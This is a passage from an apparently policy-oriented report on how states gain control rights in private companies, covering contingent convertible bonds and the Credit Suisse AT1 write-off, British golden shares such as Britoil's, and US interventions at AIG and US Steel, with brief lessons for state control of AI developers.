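*Contingent Capital* (Pennacchi, Vermaelen and Wolff, 2010) proposes a different protection against manipulation. Its bond has a conversion price far below the trigger price, which would make conversion very costly for shareholders, but they can buy the new shares back at the conversion price. If speculators drive down the price of a healthy bank, its shareholders can pay off the bondholders and keep the company. Wealthy shareholders could also use this option to keep out a state that wanted control. The bond would suit a government that mainly wanted to frighten shareholders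 into acting early.

Laboratory experiments support some of the worries about prices. In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2014) had participants trade an asset that stood for a bank's shares. In one version, conversion followed automatically when the price crossed a fixed threshold. In another, a participant acting as regulator watched the prices and decided whether to convert. Under both arrangements, prices strayed from underlying values, and conversions often happened when they should not have or failed to happen when they should have. The small markets and inexperienced traders probably exaggerated these errors, but the results suggest that letting an official decide does not correct a price that already reflects guesses about what the official will do.

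Banks have not issued CoCos with share-price triggers in significant numbers. Lengwiler and colleagues want supervisors to take market signals into account, but they consider an automatic link dangerous because expectations could become self-reinforcing.

### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse reported a common equity ratio of 14.1% for the end of 2022, so it would have had to lose about half of its common equity before a 7% trigger operated. But customers had been withdrawing money since October 2022 after a series of scandals and losses, and the withdrawals sped up on 13 March 2023, when several American banks were in trouble.

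The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) describes the events of that week in its judgment in the later test case, *Teilentscheid vom 1. Oktober 2025* (2025). On 15 March the Swiss National Bank and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. The next day the central bank lent Credit Suisse about CHF 48 billion. On 17 March it lent another CHF 20 billion under an emergency ordinance that the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, had issued the day before.

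By Sunday 19 March the authorities had arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, and FINMA wanted the bank to write off all its AT1 bonds. The bonds' terms allowed a write-off after a "viability event". One version required a commitment of extraordinary public support that would improve the bank's capital adequacy and that it needed to avoid insolvency.

At 16:24 Credit Suisse emailed FINMA to argue that no viability event had occurred. It wrote that the public support was meant to provide liquidity and that cancelling bonds would not bring in cash. It also warned that the write-off would be "a gift of ca CHF 16bn to the shareholders of the acquiring party". Two hours later FINMA replied that it would order the write-off if the bank did not carry it out. Credit Suisse asked for the order. At 20:00 the Federal Council added an article to its emergency ordinance that let FINMA require such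 write-offs, and the bank received the order by email at 22:01.

Bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion became worthless. The shareholders, who would normally have borne losses first, received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion. EU and British supervisors must impose losses in the usual order when they use their discretionary power. Swiss law did not require that order, and the bonds' sales documents warned investors about the risk, according to Lengwiler and colleagues.

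The write-off did not give anyone control of Credit Suisse. UBS got control through the merger, which the Federal Council made possible that weekend by using the ordinance to remove the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on it. Because both banks were also listed in the United States, their shareholders could not have met to vote until about two and a half months after the merger agreement, which would have been far too late.

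#### Why the authorities did not use the bail-in

FINMA had prepared a bail-in of Credit Suisse as an alternative for the same weekend. The authorities chose the merger because they thought it less likely to spread the panic to other banks. A bail-in would have turned more of Credit Suisse's bonds into equity, but the bank's immediate problem was that it was running out of cash. It would still have needed very large loans from the central bank, and Switzerland had no permanent law allowing the state to guarantee such loans. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later pointed to US securities law as a further difficulty.

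FINMA still thinks a bail-in of a very large bank needs public loans. In November 2026 it concluded that the current plan for UBS would work if the state provided a comprehensive liquidity backstop, according to AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026). FINMA also wants a secure legal basis for ordering the sale of a whole bank, so that the next government doesn't have to rely on emergency law.

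### The litigation

About 3,000 bondholders brought some 360 cases against FINMA's order. The Federal Administrative Court chose a test case brought by three companies that together held notes with a face value of $6.4 million. It revoked the order on 1 October 2025, and its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) summarises the reasons.

The court read the contract as an investor acting in good faith would understand it. Credit Suisse had enough capital at the time, and the public measures served only to secure its liquidity, so the viability event had not occurred. If it had occurred, Credit Suisse could have written off the bonds without an order from FINMA.

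FINMA therefore needed a statute that allowed it to cancel the bonds, and the court found no adequate one. Cancelling the bonds seriously interfered with property, so it required a clear legal basis. The court considered the general powers in the banking and supervision laws too vague. It also held that the article added to the emergency ordinance on the Sunday evening was unconstitutional for several reasons, including that it breached the guarantee of property.

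FINMA had also argued that the investors had no right to appeal. Swiss banking law limits appeals by creditors against protective measures, and FINMA pointed out that the bond documents mentioned this limit. The judges replied that the limit applies to creditors affected indirectly. These investors had lost their claims as a direct result of the order, and the constitution guaranteed them access to a court. Drafters of a control right therefore cannot rely on a clause against appeals to keep a dispute out of court.

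Lengwiler and colleagues argue that the viability event did occur, both because insolvency was imminent and because the state had promised help. According to a parliamentary inquiry they cite, FINMA told Credit Suisse's chairman on the Sunday morning that the bank had reached the point of non-viability for lack of liquidity, and nobody on the call contradicted this. This is good evidence that the bank was about to fail, but weaker evidence on whether the support improved its capital, which was the question that decided the case. The part of the package most like capital, a CHF 9 billion guarantee against losses, protected UBS.

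The ruling has not restored the bonds. The Federal Administrative Court has yet to decide whether to reverse the write-off, and it has suspended all the other cases until the test case is over (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. UBS did the same, saying that it wanted the court to consider its view of the facts and that the credibility of AT1 bonds was at stake (finews.asia, *UBS to Appeal Court Ruling on Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The Supreme Court suspended the effect of the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds remain worthless for now (Mondaq, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The appeal was still pending in late October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

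The same court has since supported the government in two related disputes. It rejected a former shareholder's claim for damages and, in written reasons published in September 2026, accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed that weekend (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht*, 2026). In October 2026 it released a ruling that upheld the cancellation of bonuses at Credit Suisse and overturned another decision of the Federal Administrative Court, whose reading of the law it found too narrow (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*). Both rulings should encourage FINMA and UBS, but neither settles what the bond contract meant. The bonus ruling also relied on existing banking law, which the lower court found insufficient for the bonds.

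Investors have also tried other countries' courts. A group seeking about $370 million sued Switzerland in New York, but in July 2026 an appeals court confirmed that the country was immune because it had acted as a regulator and not as a market participant, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*. That immunity does not protect a state from claims under treaties it has signed. Investors have sent Switzerland at least five notices of dispute under investment treaties, according to DLA Piper (2025). Khosa (2026), whose law firm is organising similar claims, writes in *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* that Japanese bondholders have begun an arbitration under Japan's trade agreement with Switzerland, alleging unlawful expropriation and unfair treatment. A government that takes over an AI developer with foreign investors could face similar treaty claims,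 even if its own courts approve the takeover.

### Whether ratio triggers have ever worked

No large European bank is known to have converted or written down an AT1 bond because its capital ratio fell to the trigger. When bondholders have lost their money, it has been because officials decided to impose the loss. Banco Popular's ratio was about 10% shortly before the Single Resolution Board wiped out its AT1 bonds in 2017, and Credit Suisse's was higher. In both cases depositors were withdrawing money faster than losses could appear in the accounts.

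In a similar dispute in India, an administrator appointed by the central bank wrote off about 84 billion rupees of AT1 bonds at Yes Bank in 2020, and the Bombay High Court set the decision aside in 2023 because he had lacked the power to make it. Discretionary triggers have worked immediately but then led to years of litigation. Ratio triggers might produce fewer lawsuits, since the parties would have less to argue about, but they have hardly been tested and there is no major case to confirm this.

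CoCos may still help before any trigger operates. *CoCo Issuance and Bank Fragility* (Avdjiev, Bogdanova, Bolton and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 730 issues worth $521 billion. The price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a bank's default, fell after banks issued CoCos. This indicates that the market considered the banks' other debt safer. The effect was strongest for bonds that convert into shares and for those with a mechanical trigger. Bonds with only a discretionary trigger had no significant effect.

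These results have two possible explanations. Investors may value a rule that does not depend on an official's willingness to act, or they may only welcome extra capital that will absorb losses before they do. The second explanation could hold even if no one believed that the trigger works. Larger and better-capitalised banks were also more likely to issue CoCos, so the results are harder to apply to weak banks.

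CoCo prices suggest that investors rarely gave the triggers much thought. Before Credit Suisse collapsed, the extra yield on AT1 bonds barely differed between strong and weak banks, according to research that Lengwiler and colleagues cite. After the write-off, investors demanded higher yields from the weaker banks, but most of the difference disappeared within a few months.

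## Reserving powers for the state: golden shares in British privatizations

A golden share gives the state powers over a company whether or not the company is in financial trouble, unlike bail-in and CoCos. The British government created dozens of them when it sold state-owned companies in the 1980s and 1990s. As the only owner, it could write whatever terms it liked into a company's articles of association before selling any shares, and investors who disliked the terms could offer less or not buy. A government that wanted similar powers over an AI developer would have to get them from the company's existing shareholders.

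### How the share worked

The company issued one special share, usually with a face value of £1, to a minister. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, the trade secretary exercised the share's rights in British Aerospace, and the Treasury did so in the oil company Britoil.

Shareholders in a British company can normally change its articles with a 75% vote, which would have let them remove the government's powers. To prevent this, the articles treated a change to certain listed provisions as a change to the rights of the special share. Such a change needs the consent of the affected class of shareholders, and the minister was the only member of that class.

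Michael Jack, a Treasury minister, set out the usual terms of a golden share in Hansard (1996). The government could redeem the share at any time for its face value. No person, or group acting together, could hold more than 15% of the company. Shareholders could not alter either term without the minister's written consent. Some companies' articles added further powers, which varied considerably in strength.

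Under the 15% cap, if a buyer held 25 of a company's 100 shares, the board could remove the votes from the 10 shares above the limit, leaving the buyer with 15 of the remaining 90 votes, or 16.7%. A cap made it hard to gain control by buying shares on the stock market, but it gave the minister no say in how the directors ran the company.

Other articles protected a company's assets or its existence. Oxera's *Shares in privatised companies* explains that BAA, which owned Heathrow and several other airports, needed the state's consent to dispose of some of its assets. The state could also veto BAA's winding up. Nationality rules for the chief executive and other directors appeared mainly in defence companies, often with a limit on total foreign ownership.

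The strongest power was a block of votes that could be used only when someone tried to take over the company. English law had already accepted something similar in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), where the House of Lords upheld an article that gave a director three votes per share on any resolution to remove him. Britoil's golden share carried votes of this kind, which makes it the closest British precedent for a contingent control right. The government had dropped the design by 1996, when Jack told MPs that special shares carried no right to vote at general meetings.

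### Britoil's contingent votes

Britoil took over the oil exploration and production business of the state-owned British National Oil Corporation, and the government sold Britoil in two stages, in 1982 and 1985. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, defended the draft articles in a March 1982 debate recorded in Hansard's *Memorandum and articles of association*.

Article 71 had two triggers. Under Article 71(B), the minister could act on "reasonable grounds for believing" that someone had obtained control of the board or was trying to, and had to give the board written notice of those grounds. This trigger was discretionary, and the minister who gained the power also decided whether the grounds existed. Article 71(C) was closer to automatic. As Lawson explained in Hansard (1988), it took effect if anyone made a formal offer for more than 50% of the shares or obtained control of that many.

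Once 71(C) applied, the minister could call a general meeting and use the £1 share to outvote the holders of all of Britoil's roughly 504 million ordinary shares on any resolution. A vote on business policy would have achieved little, because article 92 left management to the directors "to the exclusion of the company in general meeting". The state could take control only by replacing the board. Unless the articles offered a quicker route, that would probably have taken weeks, because company law requires 28 days' notice of a resolution to remove a director.

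Lawson called the powers "passive" because only outside events could trigger them. He did not want them to allow "backdoor interference" in the company's affairs, but he expected them to be "the most formidable deterrent" to an unacceptable buyer.

Several MPs doubted that the clause would work. Merlyn Rees pointed out that by the time a minister had reasonable grounds, a bidder might already have bought control in an early-morning raid on the market. Gordon Wilson thought that a bidder could use the word "reasonable" as grounds to go to court, and that the European Court would not accept the British national interest as a reason to keep out a European company. Absolute discretion, he thought, would have been safer. Dick Douglas objected that the state could outvote investors without having any money of its own at risk. He also warned that a Labour government might take golden shares in the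 country's hundred largest companies.

#### BP's bid

In December 1987 BP, which had built up a 29.9% stake in Britoil, bid £2.27 billion for the company. Britoil resisted, and the American oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) bought a rival stake. The Takeover Panel, which oversees British takeover bids, allowed BP's offer to go ahead. The Treasury then said it would use the golden share "to prevent any bidder from gaining control of the Britoil board", according to The Press' *B.P. bid rejected* (1987).

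Ministers were less definite about the details. Hansard records that Norman Lamont, a Treasury minister, told MPs he was still considering whether article 71(B) applied. On 11 January 1988 Lawson, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, confirmed that he would use the share in the present circumstances but refused to promise that this position would last.

BP kept buying, and by 1 February Arco had agreed to sell it another 24% of Britoil, which Lawson told MPs would take BP's holding to nearly 54% (Hansard, 1988). That was enough to trigger article 71(C), but the government opened talks with BP instead of replacing the board. Three days later the trade secretary announced that he would not refer the takeover to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission (Hansard, 1988). Lawson announced a settlement on 23 February (Hansard, 1988). BP now held 79.8% of Britoil and had been paying 500 pence a share,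 according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Remove Major Obstacle to Britoil Sale*.

BP gave the government a series of assurances:

- It would seek to increase the recoverable reserves in Britoil's North Sea fields by at least 5%.
- It planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million by both companies in 1988.
- It would manage the two companies' British exploration and production from Glasgow, along with BP's Norwegian and Irish interests, and the takeover would not reduce the total number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen.
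- It would agree with the government on a chairman who had no previous links to BP, and on a majority of the other non-executive directors.

BP kept the right to nominate the chief executive and the executive directors. The government would not use its special rights as long as BP honored its promises. If it did not, Lawson said, ministers could still use the share "to remove the entire board of Britoil". The share had become a way to enforce business promises made in a deal to which Britoil was not a party.

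#### Why ministers settled

Lawson argued that he had promised only to stop an *unacceptable* change of control, and that BP was acceptable now that it had given assurances. Some of his supporters added that the share was meant to keep foreigners out, and that the American company Arco was no longer a contender. But in 1982 Lawson had also said it was important to protect Britoil "as an independent company, responsible for its own management and business strategy". He had not made clear whether keeping Britoil independent mattered more than keeping foreigners out, so he could choose the easier aim when BP made its bid.

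If the government had used its votes, it would also have appointed the board of a company whose profits mostly belonged to BP, and those directors would still have owed duties to the company. It would have needed a plan for Britoil and some idea of when to hand back control. BP may well have guessed that ministers did not want these responsibilities. An AI developer could make the same guess about a government that had the right to take it over but nobody ready to run it.

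In July 1990 the government announced that it would redeem the share. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, told MPs that BP had met its commitments (Hansard, 1990). He said Britoil's reserves were up 24.5%, BP's Scottish operations had about 500 more jobs, and 87 wells were due that year. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, replied that Parliament's Energy Committee was not convinced BP had acted in the spirit of its employment assurances and wanted the government to keep the share for the time being. He also complained that BP was counting wells on acreage it had sold. Morrison himself attributed 20 of the 87 wells to other companies' "farm-outs" and to Oryx. McGregor, in the *Herald*, had already contrasted the committee's critical findings with the government's softer line.

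The government could not sell the share to BP, which might have paid a good deal to be rid of it, because the articles allowed only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor to hold it (Hansard, 1990). The government was entitled only to the share's £1 face value. Lawson had promised in 1982 to inform Parliament before any redemption, but ministers did not need its consent. A drafter who fears that a future government will give up a control right too cheaply would have to require parliamentary consent in legislation.

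### Jaguar, the generators and the defence companies

The government's golden share in Jaguar capped any one holding at 15% until the end of 1990. In 1989 Ford and General Motors both wanted to invest in the carmaker, and Jaguar's managers were negotiating a minority stake with General Motors. On 31 October the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, unexpectedly announced that he would lift the cap early if the shareholders voted for it. Within days Jaguar accepted a bid from Ford worth about £1.6 billion. The managers had been relying on the cap for protection, but the government did not need their agreement to give it up.

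Ministers were firmer over National Power and PowerGen, the two largest electricity generators in England and Wales. In 1996 Southern Company, an American utility, was considering a bid for National Power. The government announced that it would use its golden shares to block a takeover of either generator, and Southern did not bid. This threat was more credible than the one over Britoil, because ministers could stop a bidder by refusing to lift a cap, whereas at Britoil they would have had to call a meeting, dismiss the board and find another. But Jaguar had a similar cap, so the willingness of the government in office to use its powers mattered at least as much as how they were worded.

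British Aerospace (now BAE Systems) and Rolls-Royce kept their golden shares, but ministers loosened the limits. They raised the cap on total foreign ownership from 15% to 29.5%, then to 49.5% in 1998, and dropped it in 2002. They kept a 15% limit on any single foreign holding and rules on the nationality of directors. In a letter about Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials, HM Treasury (1987) had distinguished golden shares that secured permanent British control for defence or strategic reasons from those that temporarily protected a young industry. Jaguar's golden share was temporary. An AI agreement would need to specify which kind it was creating, since a developer might accept a five-year right but refuse a permanent one.

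### How many there were, and what difference they made

By November 1998 the government had issued 51 golden shares in privatizations and still held 20, according to Hansard (1998). Of those 20, 17 had no time limit. Those in the Rosyth and Devonport dockyards would expire when the dockyards completed certain nuclear works, which is a useful precedent for ending a control right after an event rather than on a date. A later House of Lords answer, also in Hansard, lists 32 companies whose golden shares had expired or been redeemed, with the caveat that the list may be incomplete. Of these companies, 22 were regional electricity or water companies.

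Neither answer gives the number of times ministers used or waived their powers. The lawyer R. B. Jack wrote in *How Level a Playing Field Does Company Law Provide* that in takeovers the golden share had been "more often waived than exercised", which fits the Britoil and Jaguar cases. The shares may still have deterred other bids, because a company that decides not to bid usually leaves no record.

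Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio studied 141 privatized companies in OECD countries between 1996 and 2000 in *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009). Governments still controlled 62.4% of the companies at the end of 2000, if a golden share counts as control. Common-law countries, such as Britain, tended to use golden shares, while civil-law countries tended to keep large stakes. When the economists counted both methods, they found no link between legal tradition and the extent of government control.

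The 62.4% figure is a poor measure of command because it puts an unused veto in the same category as a majority stake. An earlier version of the paper also compared the companies' market-to-book ratios with those of similar private firms. The gap narrowed over time even though governments had not given up control. This is mildly reassuring for investors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of golden shares, because governments chose which companies to keep control over and may have chosen the ones with the best prospects.

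### What the European courts allowed

Golden shares were common in European privatizations, and some gave governments more power than a majority shareholder would have, according to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005). The European Commission argued that many of them deterred investors from other member states and so broke the EU treaty's rule on the free movement of capital. By the time TotalFina was bidding for the French oil company Elf Aquitaine in 1999, the Commission was targeting both Elf's golden share and BAA's 15% cap, The Independent reported.

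Under the case law, a state may restrict investment to protect public security or another overriding public interest, provided the restriction goes no further than necessary. In June 2002 the Court of Justice applied this test to France and Belgium on the same day. Both governments said they were protecting energy supplies, and the Court accepted that aim. France lost because its minister could block an investor from acquiring a larger stake in Elf, and the rules did not indicate the grounds for refusal.

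Belgium won its case over golden shares in a gas supplier, Distrigaz, and a pipeline company, SNTC. The companies had to notify the minister before they sold or pledged strategic assets such as pipelines, but they did not need permission. The minister had 21 days to object. Government representatives on the companies' boards could also challenge management decisions that threatened national energy policy, again within short deadlines. The minister had to give reasons, and the companies could go to court.

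In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), the British government defended BAA's golden share as an ordinary company-law arrangement that any private company could adopt. It did not claim that the share served a public interest. The Court rejected the government's argument because BAA's articles of association had needed a minister's approval under the Airports Act 1986, so the state had acted as a public authority. Three years later, a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA.

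Germany made a similar argument about Volkswagen. A 1960 law capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and let holders of 20% of the votes block important decisions, which normally takes 25%. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20%. Germany said the law merely reproduced an agreement between the state, workers and trade unions, but the Court ruled in 2007 that turning the agreement into legislation made it a national measure. It also found that Germany had not explained why protecting workers required giving the state such a strong position. Germany removed the voting cap but kept the 20% blocking minority, and in 2013 the Court accepted that this complied with its ruling. Calling a state's control right "contractual" may therefore offer little protection if the right depends on legislation or official approval.

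The Portuguese state held 500 special shares in Portugal Telecom, which gave it a veto over important decisions. On 30 June 2010 it used them to stop the company from selling its stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator, to Telefónica of Spain for €7.15 billion. Shareholders had approved the sale with about 74% of the votes cast. Eight days later the Court ruled the special rights unlawful, because Portugal had not shown a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to the public interest and had set no precise criteria for using them. The sale went ahead that summer for €7.5 billion. The veto had delayed it by a few weeks and helped to raise the price.

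A drafter can take four requirements from the Belgian case and the ones that governments lost:

1. The document names the public interest that the power protects.
2. It limits the power to particular decisions and gives precise, objective criteria for using it.
3. The government has to act within a fixed time, after which the company may proceed.
4. The government gives reasons, and a court can review them.

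Britoil's article 71 would probably have failed. Its 50% trigger was precise enough, but the votes it gave the state covered every subject and had no obvious connection to a stated public interest. British ministers at the time regarded vagueness as normal. In Hansard (1995), Sir George Young told MPs that it was "not possible to define in advance the circumstances in which they will be exercised". The dangers of an AI developer are also hard to list in advance, and the Belgian model helps partly because it is narrow. It lets the state act on its own judgment, but only over certain assets and for a few weeks at a time.

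### The law in Britain now, and Royal Mail

The EU's rules on free movement of capital no longer bind Britain, and the last directly enforceable rights under them lapsed at the end of 2023. Ministers can therefore create golden shares that the Court of Justice would have struck down. They must still respect company law and the property rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the courts would probably review a minister's decision to use a share for a public purpose. Britain's trade agreement with the EU also restricts nationality requirements for directors, subject to exceptions. Meeting the four requirements is still good protection against a legal challenge, even where it is not required by statute.

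Britain also has less need for golden shares to stop unwelcome buyers. Keystone Law argues that the National Security and Investment Act 2021 makes them redundant in most circumstances. Under the Act, ministers can block an acquisition on national security grounds, attach conditions to it or reverse it, and buyers of significant stakes in certain AI companies must notify the government first. Ministers can also use an order to appoint someone to run or supervise the company's activities. But the government can use these powers only if someone is acquiring control of a company or of certain assets, so they don't help when a developer becomes dangerous under its existing owners.

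General law can replace a golden share, as it did when the government limited a foreign stake in BP, the buyer of Britoil. The government took no golden share when it sold its remaining BP stock in 1987 because BP had always been a private-sector company, Lamont explained in Hansard (1988). The Kuwait Investment Office then acquired more than 19% of BP. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission recommended that the Office cut its holding to 9.9%, and the government agreed.

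Even so, interest in golden shares has returned. ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* links the revival in Europe to industrial policy and worries about economic security. The US government took a golden share in US Steel in 2025, and Chinese state bodies hold small special stakes in technology companies. Britain's new example is Royal Mail, whose parent company, IDS, agreed to a takeover by the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's EP Group. The offer was worth 370 pence a share, or about £3.6 billion, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024).

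Under the government's share, Royal Mail needs government approval to move its headquarters or tax residence abroad, with very limited exceptions. The restrictions also bind future owners, according to Logistics Manager's *UK government approves Royal Mail takeover by Czech billionaire*. The BBC's *Royal Mail takeover by Czech billionaire approved* reported that the share also covers major changes of ownership. The government's published summary of the share's powers does not mention this, so a drafter should check the articles of association. EP Group has since issued the £1 share to the government, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Daniel Křetínský míří do čela představenstva britské pošty, oznámila EP Group*.

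The share gives the state no votes on the board and no right to step in if postal deliveries stop. The rest of the agreement is in the deed, in which EP Group made promises directly to the business secretary. These promises are separate from the "post-offer undertakings" that the Takeover Panel enforces, so the government itself can presumably sue EP Group if it breaks them. BP gave its 1988 assurances in a letter, and the only sanction Lawson mentioned was a threat to dismiss the board.

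Royal Mail also differs from the companies of the 1980s because the government had sold all its shares by 2015 and obtained the golden share from private owners nearly a decade later. According to the deed, EP Group agreed "freely and voluntarily", but it also needed the government to clear its takeover. A government with no shares in an AI developer might have similar leverage when the developer or a prospective buyer needs official approval.

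## Acquiring state rights in firms already in private hands: the United States and China

A government that has never owned a company cannot reserve powers for itself before a sale, as British ministers did. It has to bargain for them, using something the company wants. American officials have used loans, merger approvals and grants since 2008, and Chinese officials have used licences.

| Company | What the government could withhold | What it received | Trigger |
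|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, 2008 | An $85 billion emergency loan | Preferred shares with nearly 80% of the votes, held by a trust | None |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Capital to keep them solvent | Preferred shares, and warrants for 79.9% of the ordinary shares | None |
| US Steel, 2025 | Approval of its sale to a Japanese buyer | A golden share with vetoes and one director | None |
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion of promised public money | Ordinary shares and a warrant for more | For the warrant, Intel's stake in its foundry business falling below 51% |
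| ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries, 2021 and 2023 | Permission to distribute news and video | About 1% of a subsidiary, with a board seat | None |

### AIG: a rescue loan

American International Group (AIG), a very large insurer, had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage-related debt. When that debt lost value in 2008, the investors it had insured demanded cash. On Friday 12 September AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By the following Tuesday it estimated that it needed $93 billion and expected to run out of money the next day.

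The New York Fed first asked private banks to arrange a loan to AIG. The banks drafted terms for a $75 billion loan, including a 79.9% equity stake in AIG, but decided the loan was too risky even on those terms. The Federal Reserve then offered $85 billion on much the same conditions, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018). The Department was defending the government's bargain, so it had good reason to stress that private lenders had wanted the same stake.

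Nobody could compel AIG to accept the loan, but the alternative was bankruptcy. All but one of its directors voted for the loan that evening, and the shareholders had no vote. AIG also had to replace its chief executive, and the government chose a successor, who started two days later. Because AIG needed the loan, the government was able to change the company's leadership almost six months before it had any votes, as AIG did not issue its voting shares until March 2009.

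The first draft of the AIG rescue would have given the government warrants, which carry no votes until exercised. Officials instead chose preferred shares that could vote immediately and convert into ordinary shares later. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) puts the agreed stake at 79.9% and the voting power of these shares at 77.9%. The other 2% is covered by a separate warrant that AIG gave the Treasury in a later round of support.

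#### The trust and its trustees

Government lawyers doubted that the Treasury or the New York Fed could legally hold voting shares in AIG. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, thought of putting the shares in a trust to get around the problem, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015). The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* says the bank also used a trust because it did not want control of an insurer to conflict with its work on monetary policy and bank supervision.

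The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) named three trustees, who held the shares for the sole benefit of the Treasury. Its main terms were:

- The trustees could vote to elect and remove directors and to amend the charter. If they could not agree, the majority decided.
- They could not join AIG's board or manage its daily business. They also could not elect anyone who had been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the previous year.
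- The New York Fed appointed the trustees. It could remove one whom it reasonably found untrustworthy or neglectful, and it had to approve any sale of the shares.
- The trustees had to act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believed was not against the Treasury's interests.

The agreement left most votes to the trustees' discretion but specified how they should vote on several charter amendments. In practice, the trustees were not fully independent of the New York Fed. All three of the original trustees had worked for the Federal Reserve System or served on one of its boards. The Court of Federal Claims found that they received their information about AIG through the New York Fed and consulted it before choosing directors. They did, however, hire a recruitment firm to look for candidates, whom they put forward at the June 2009 shareholder meeting. If trustees are meant to resist pressure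 from the state, the agreement also needs to cover who briefs them and whom they may consult.

#### Finding enough shares

AIG's charter allowed 5 billion ordinary shares, of which about 3 billion already existed. For new shares to make up 79.9% of the total, AIG would have needed:

3 billion × 0.799 / 0.201 ≈ 11.9 billion new shares

AIG had room to issue only 2 billion more shares. The trust agreement required the trustees to vote to raise the limit to 19 billion. But shareholders had already sued in Delaware, and AIG had conceded that ordinary shareholders were entitled to a separate vote on any increase. In June 2009 those shareholders rejected a smaller increase, to 9.225 billion.

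At the same meeting, shareholders approved a reverse split that combined every 20 shares into one but left the limit of 5 billion shares unchanged. AIG now had about 150 million ordinary shares and could issue another 4.85 billion. By the same formula, a 79.9% stake required only about 600 million new shares. In 2011 the government converted its preferred stock into more than 562 million ordinary shares.

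Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, alleged that officials had engineered the split to avoid the separate vote. Two courts rejected this claim for lack of evidence and accepted that the main purpose was to raise the share price above the New York Stock Exchange's $1 minimum. But the split also solved a problem for the government, which had signed an agreement for shares that AIG could not yet issue in full.

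The government sold all its ordinary shares by December 2012. Its total support for AIG, which had grown to about $182 billion, returned a net $22.7 billion to taxpayers, according to the Department of Justice.

#### The Starr litigation

Starr, whose controlling shareholder was AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. The Court of Federal Claims ruled in June 2015 that taking the equity had been an "illegal exaction". Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans, but it did not mention taking equity in the borrower. The judge also gave little weight to the AIG board's consent because the company had no bargaining power. He awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan.

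In *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit threw out the finding that the Federal Reserve had taken AIG's shares illegally. It held that any harm from the equity term was done to AIG, so the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. The court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve was allowed to take the shares. In March 2018 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

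The appeal ruling makes the board's consent valuable to a government, because shareholders may be unable to sue over harm to the company if the board refuses to. The protection is weaker if a later board changes its mind and decides to sue. AIG's directors refused to sue in January 2013, even though the government had already sold its shares.

The Federal Reserve could not make the same loan to a single failing company today, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited emergency lending under section 13(3) to programmes open to a broad group of borrowers. In any case, a rescue loan gives the state leverage only over a company short of money, which a dangerous AI developer might not be.

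### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In the same month as the AIG rescue, the Treasury promised capital to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. Each gave the Treasury senior preferred shares and a warrant to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares for a nominal price. A stake of 80% or more might have forced the government to add the companies' enormous debts to its own accounts.

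The state's control came from a law passed that July, not from the warrants. The law let the regulator place both companies in conservatorship, a form of administration in which the regulator takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders. By the end of 2025 the government had controlled the companies for 17 years, and the Treasury still had not exercised the warrants, which expire in September 2028.

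### US Steel: a merger approval

In December 2023 the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel, about 40% more than the market price. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for threats to national security, could not agree on what to do. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025 but allowed his successors to reconsider. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the $14.1 billion purchase that June.

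The government made its approval conditional on a national security agreement. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion, keep US Steel incorporated in the United States and appoint US citizens to its board and important management jobs. Paoli (2025) reports that the government also required a golden share. US Steel issued a single share of "Class G" preferred stock with no economic value. S&P Global quoted David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, who said it was "not normal" for the government to receive shares in companies that it reviews.

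The share lets the government appoint one independent director. Accounts by S&P Global and Newsio (2025) list the decisions that also need its consent:

- reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment;
- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad;
- transferring production or jobs out of the United States;
- closing or idling American plants, with a specific commitment on Granite City Works in Illinois through 2027;
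- cutting employees' base salaries through 2030;
- buying American businesses that compete with US Steel or its suppliers;
- certain decisions about trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

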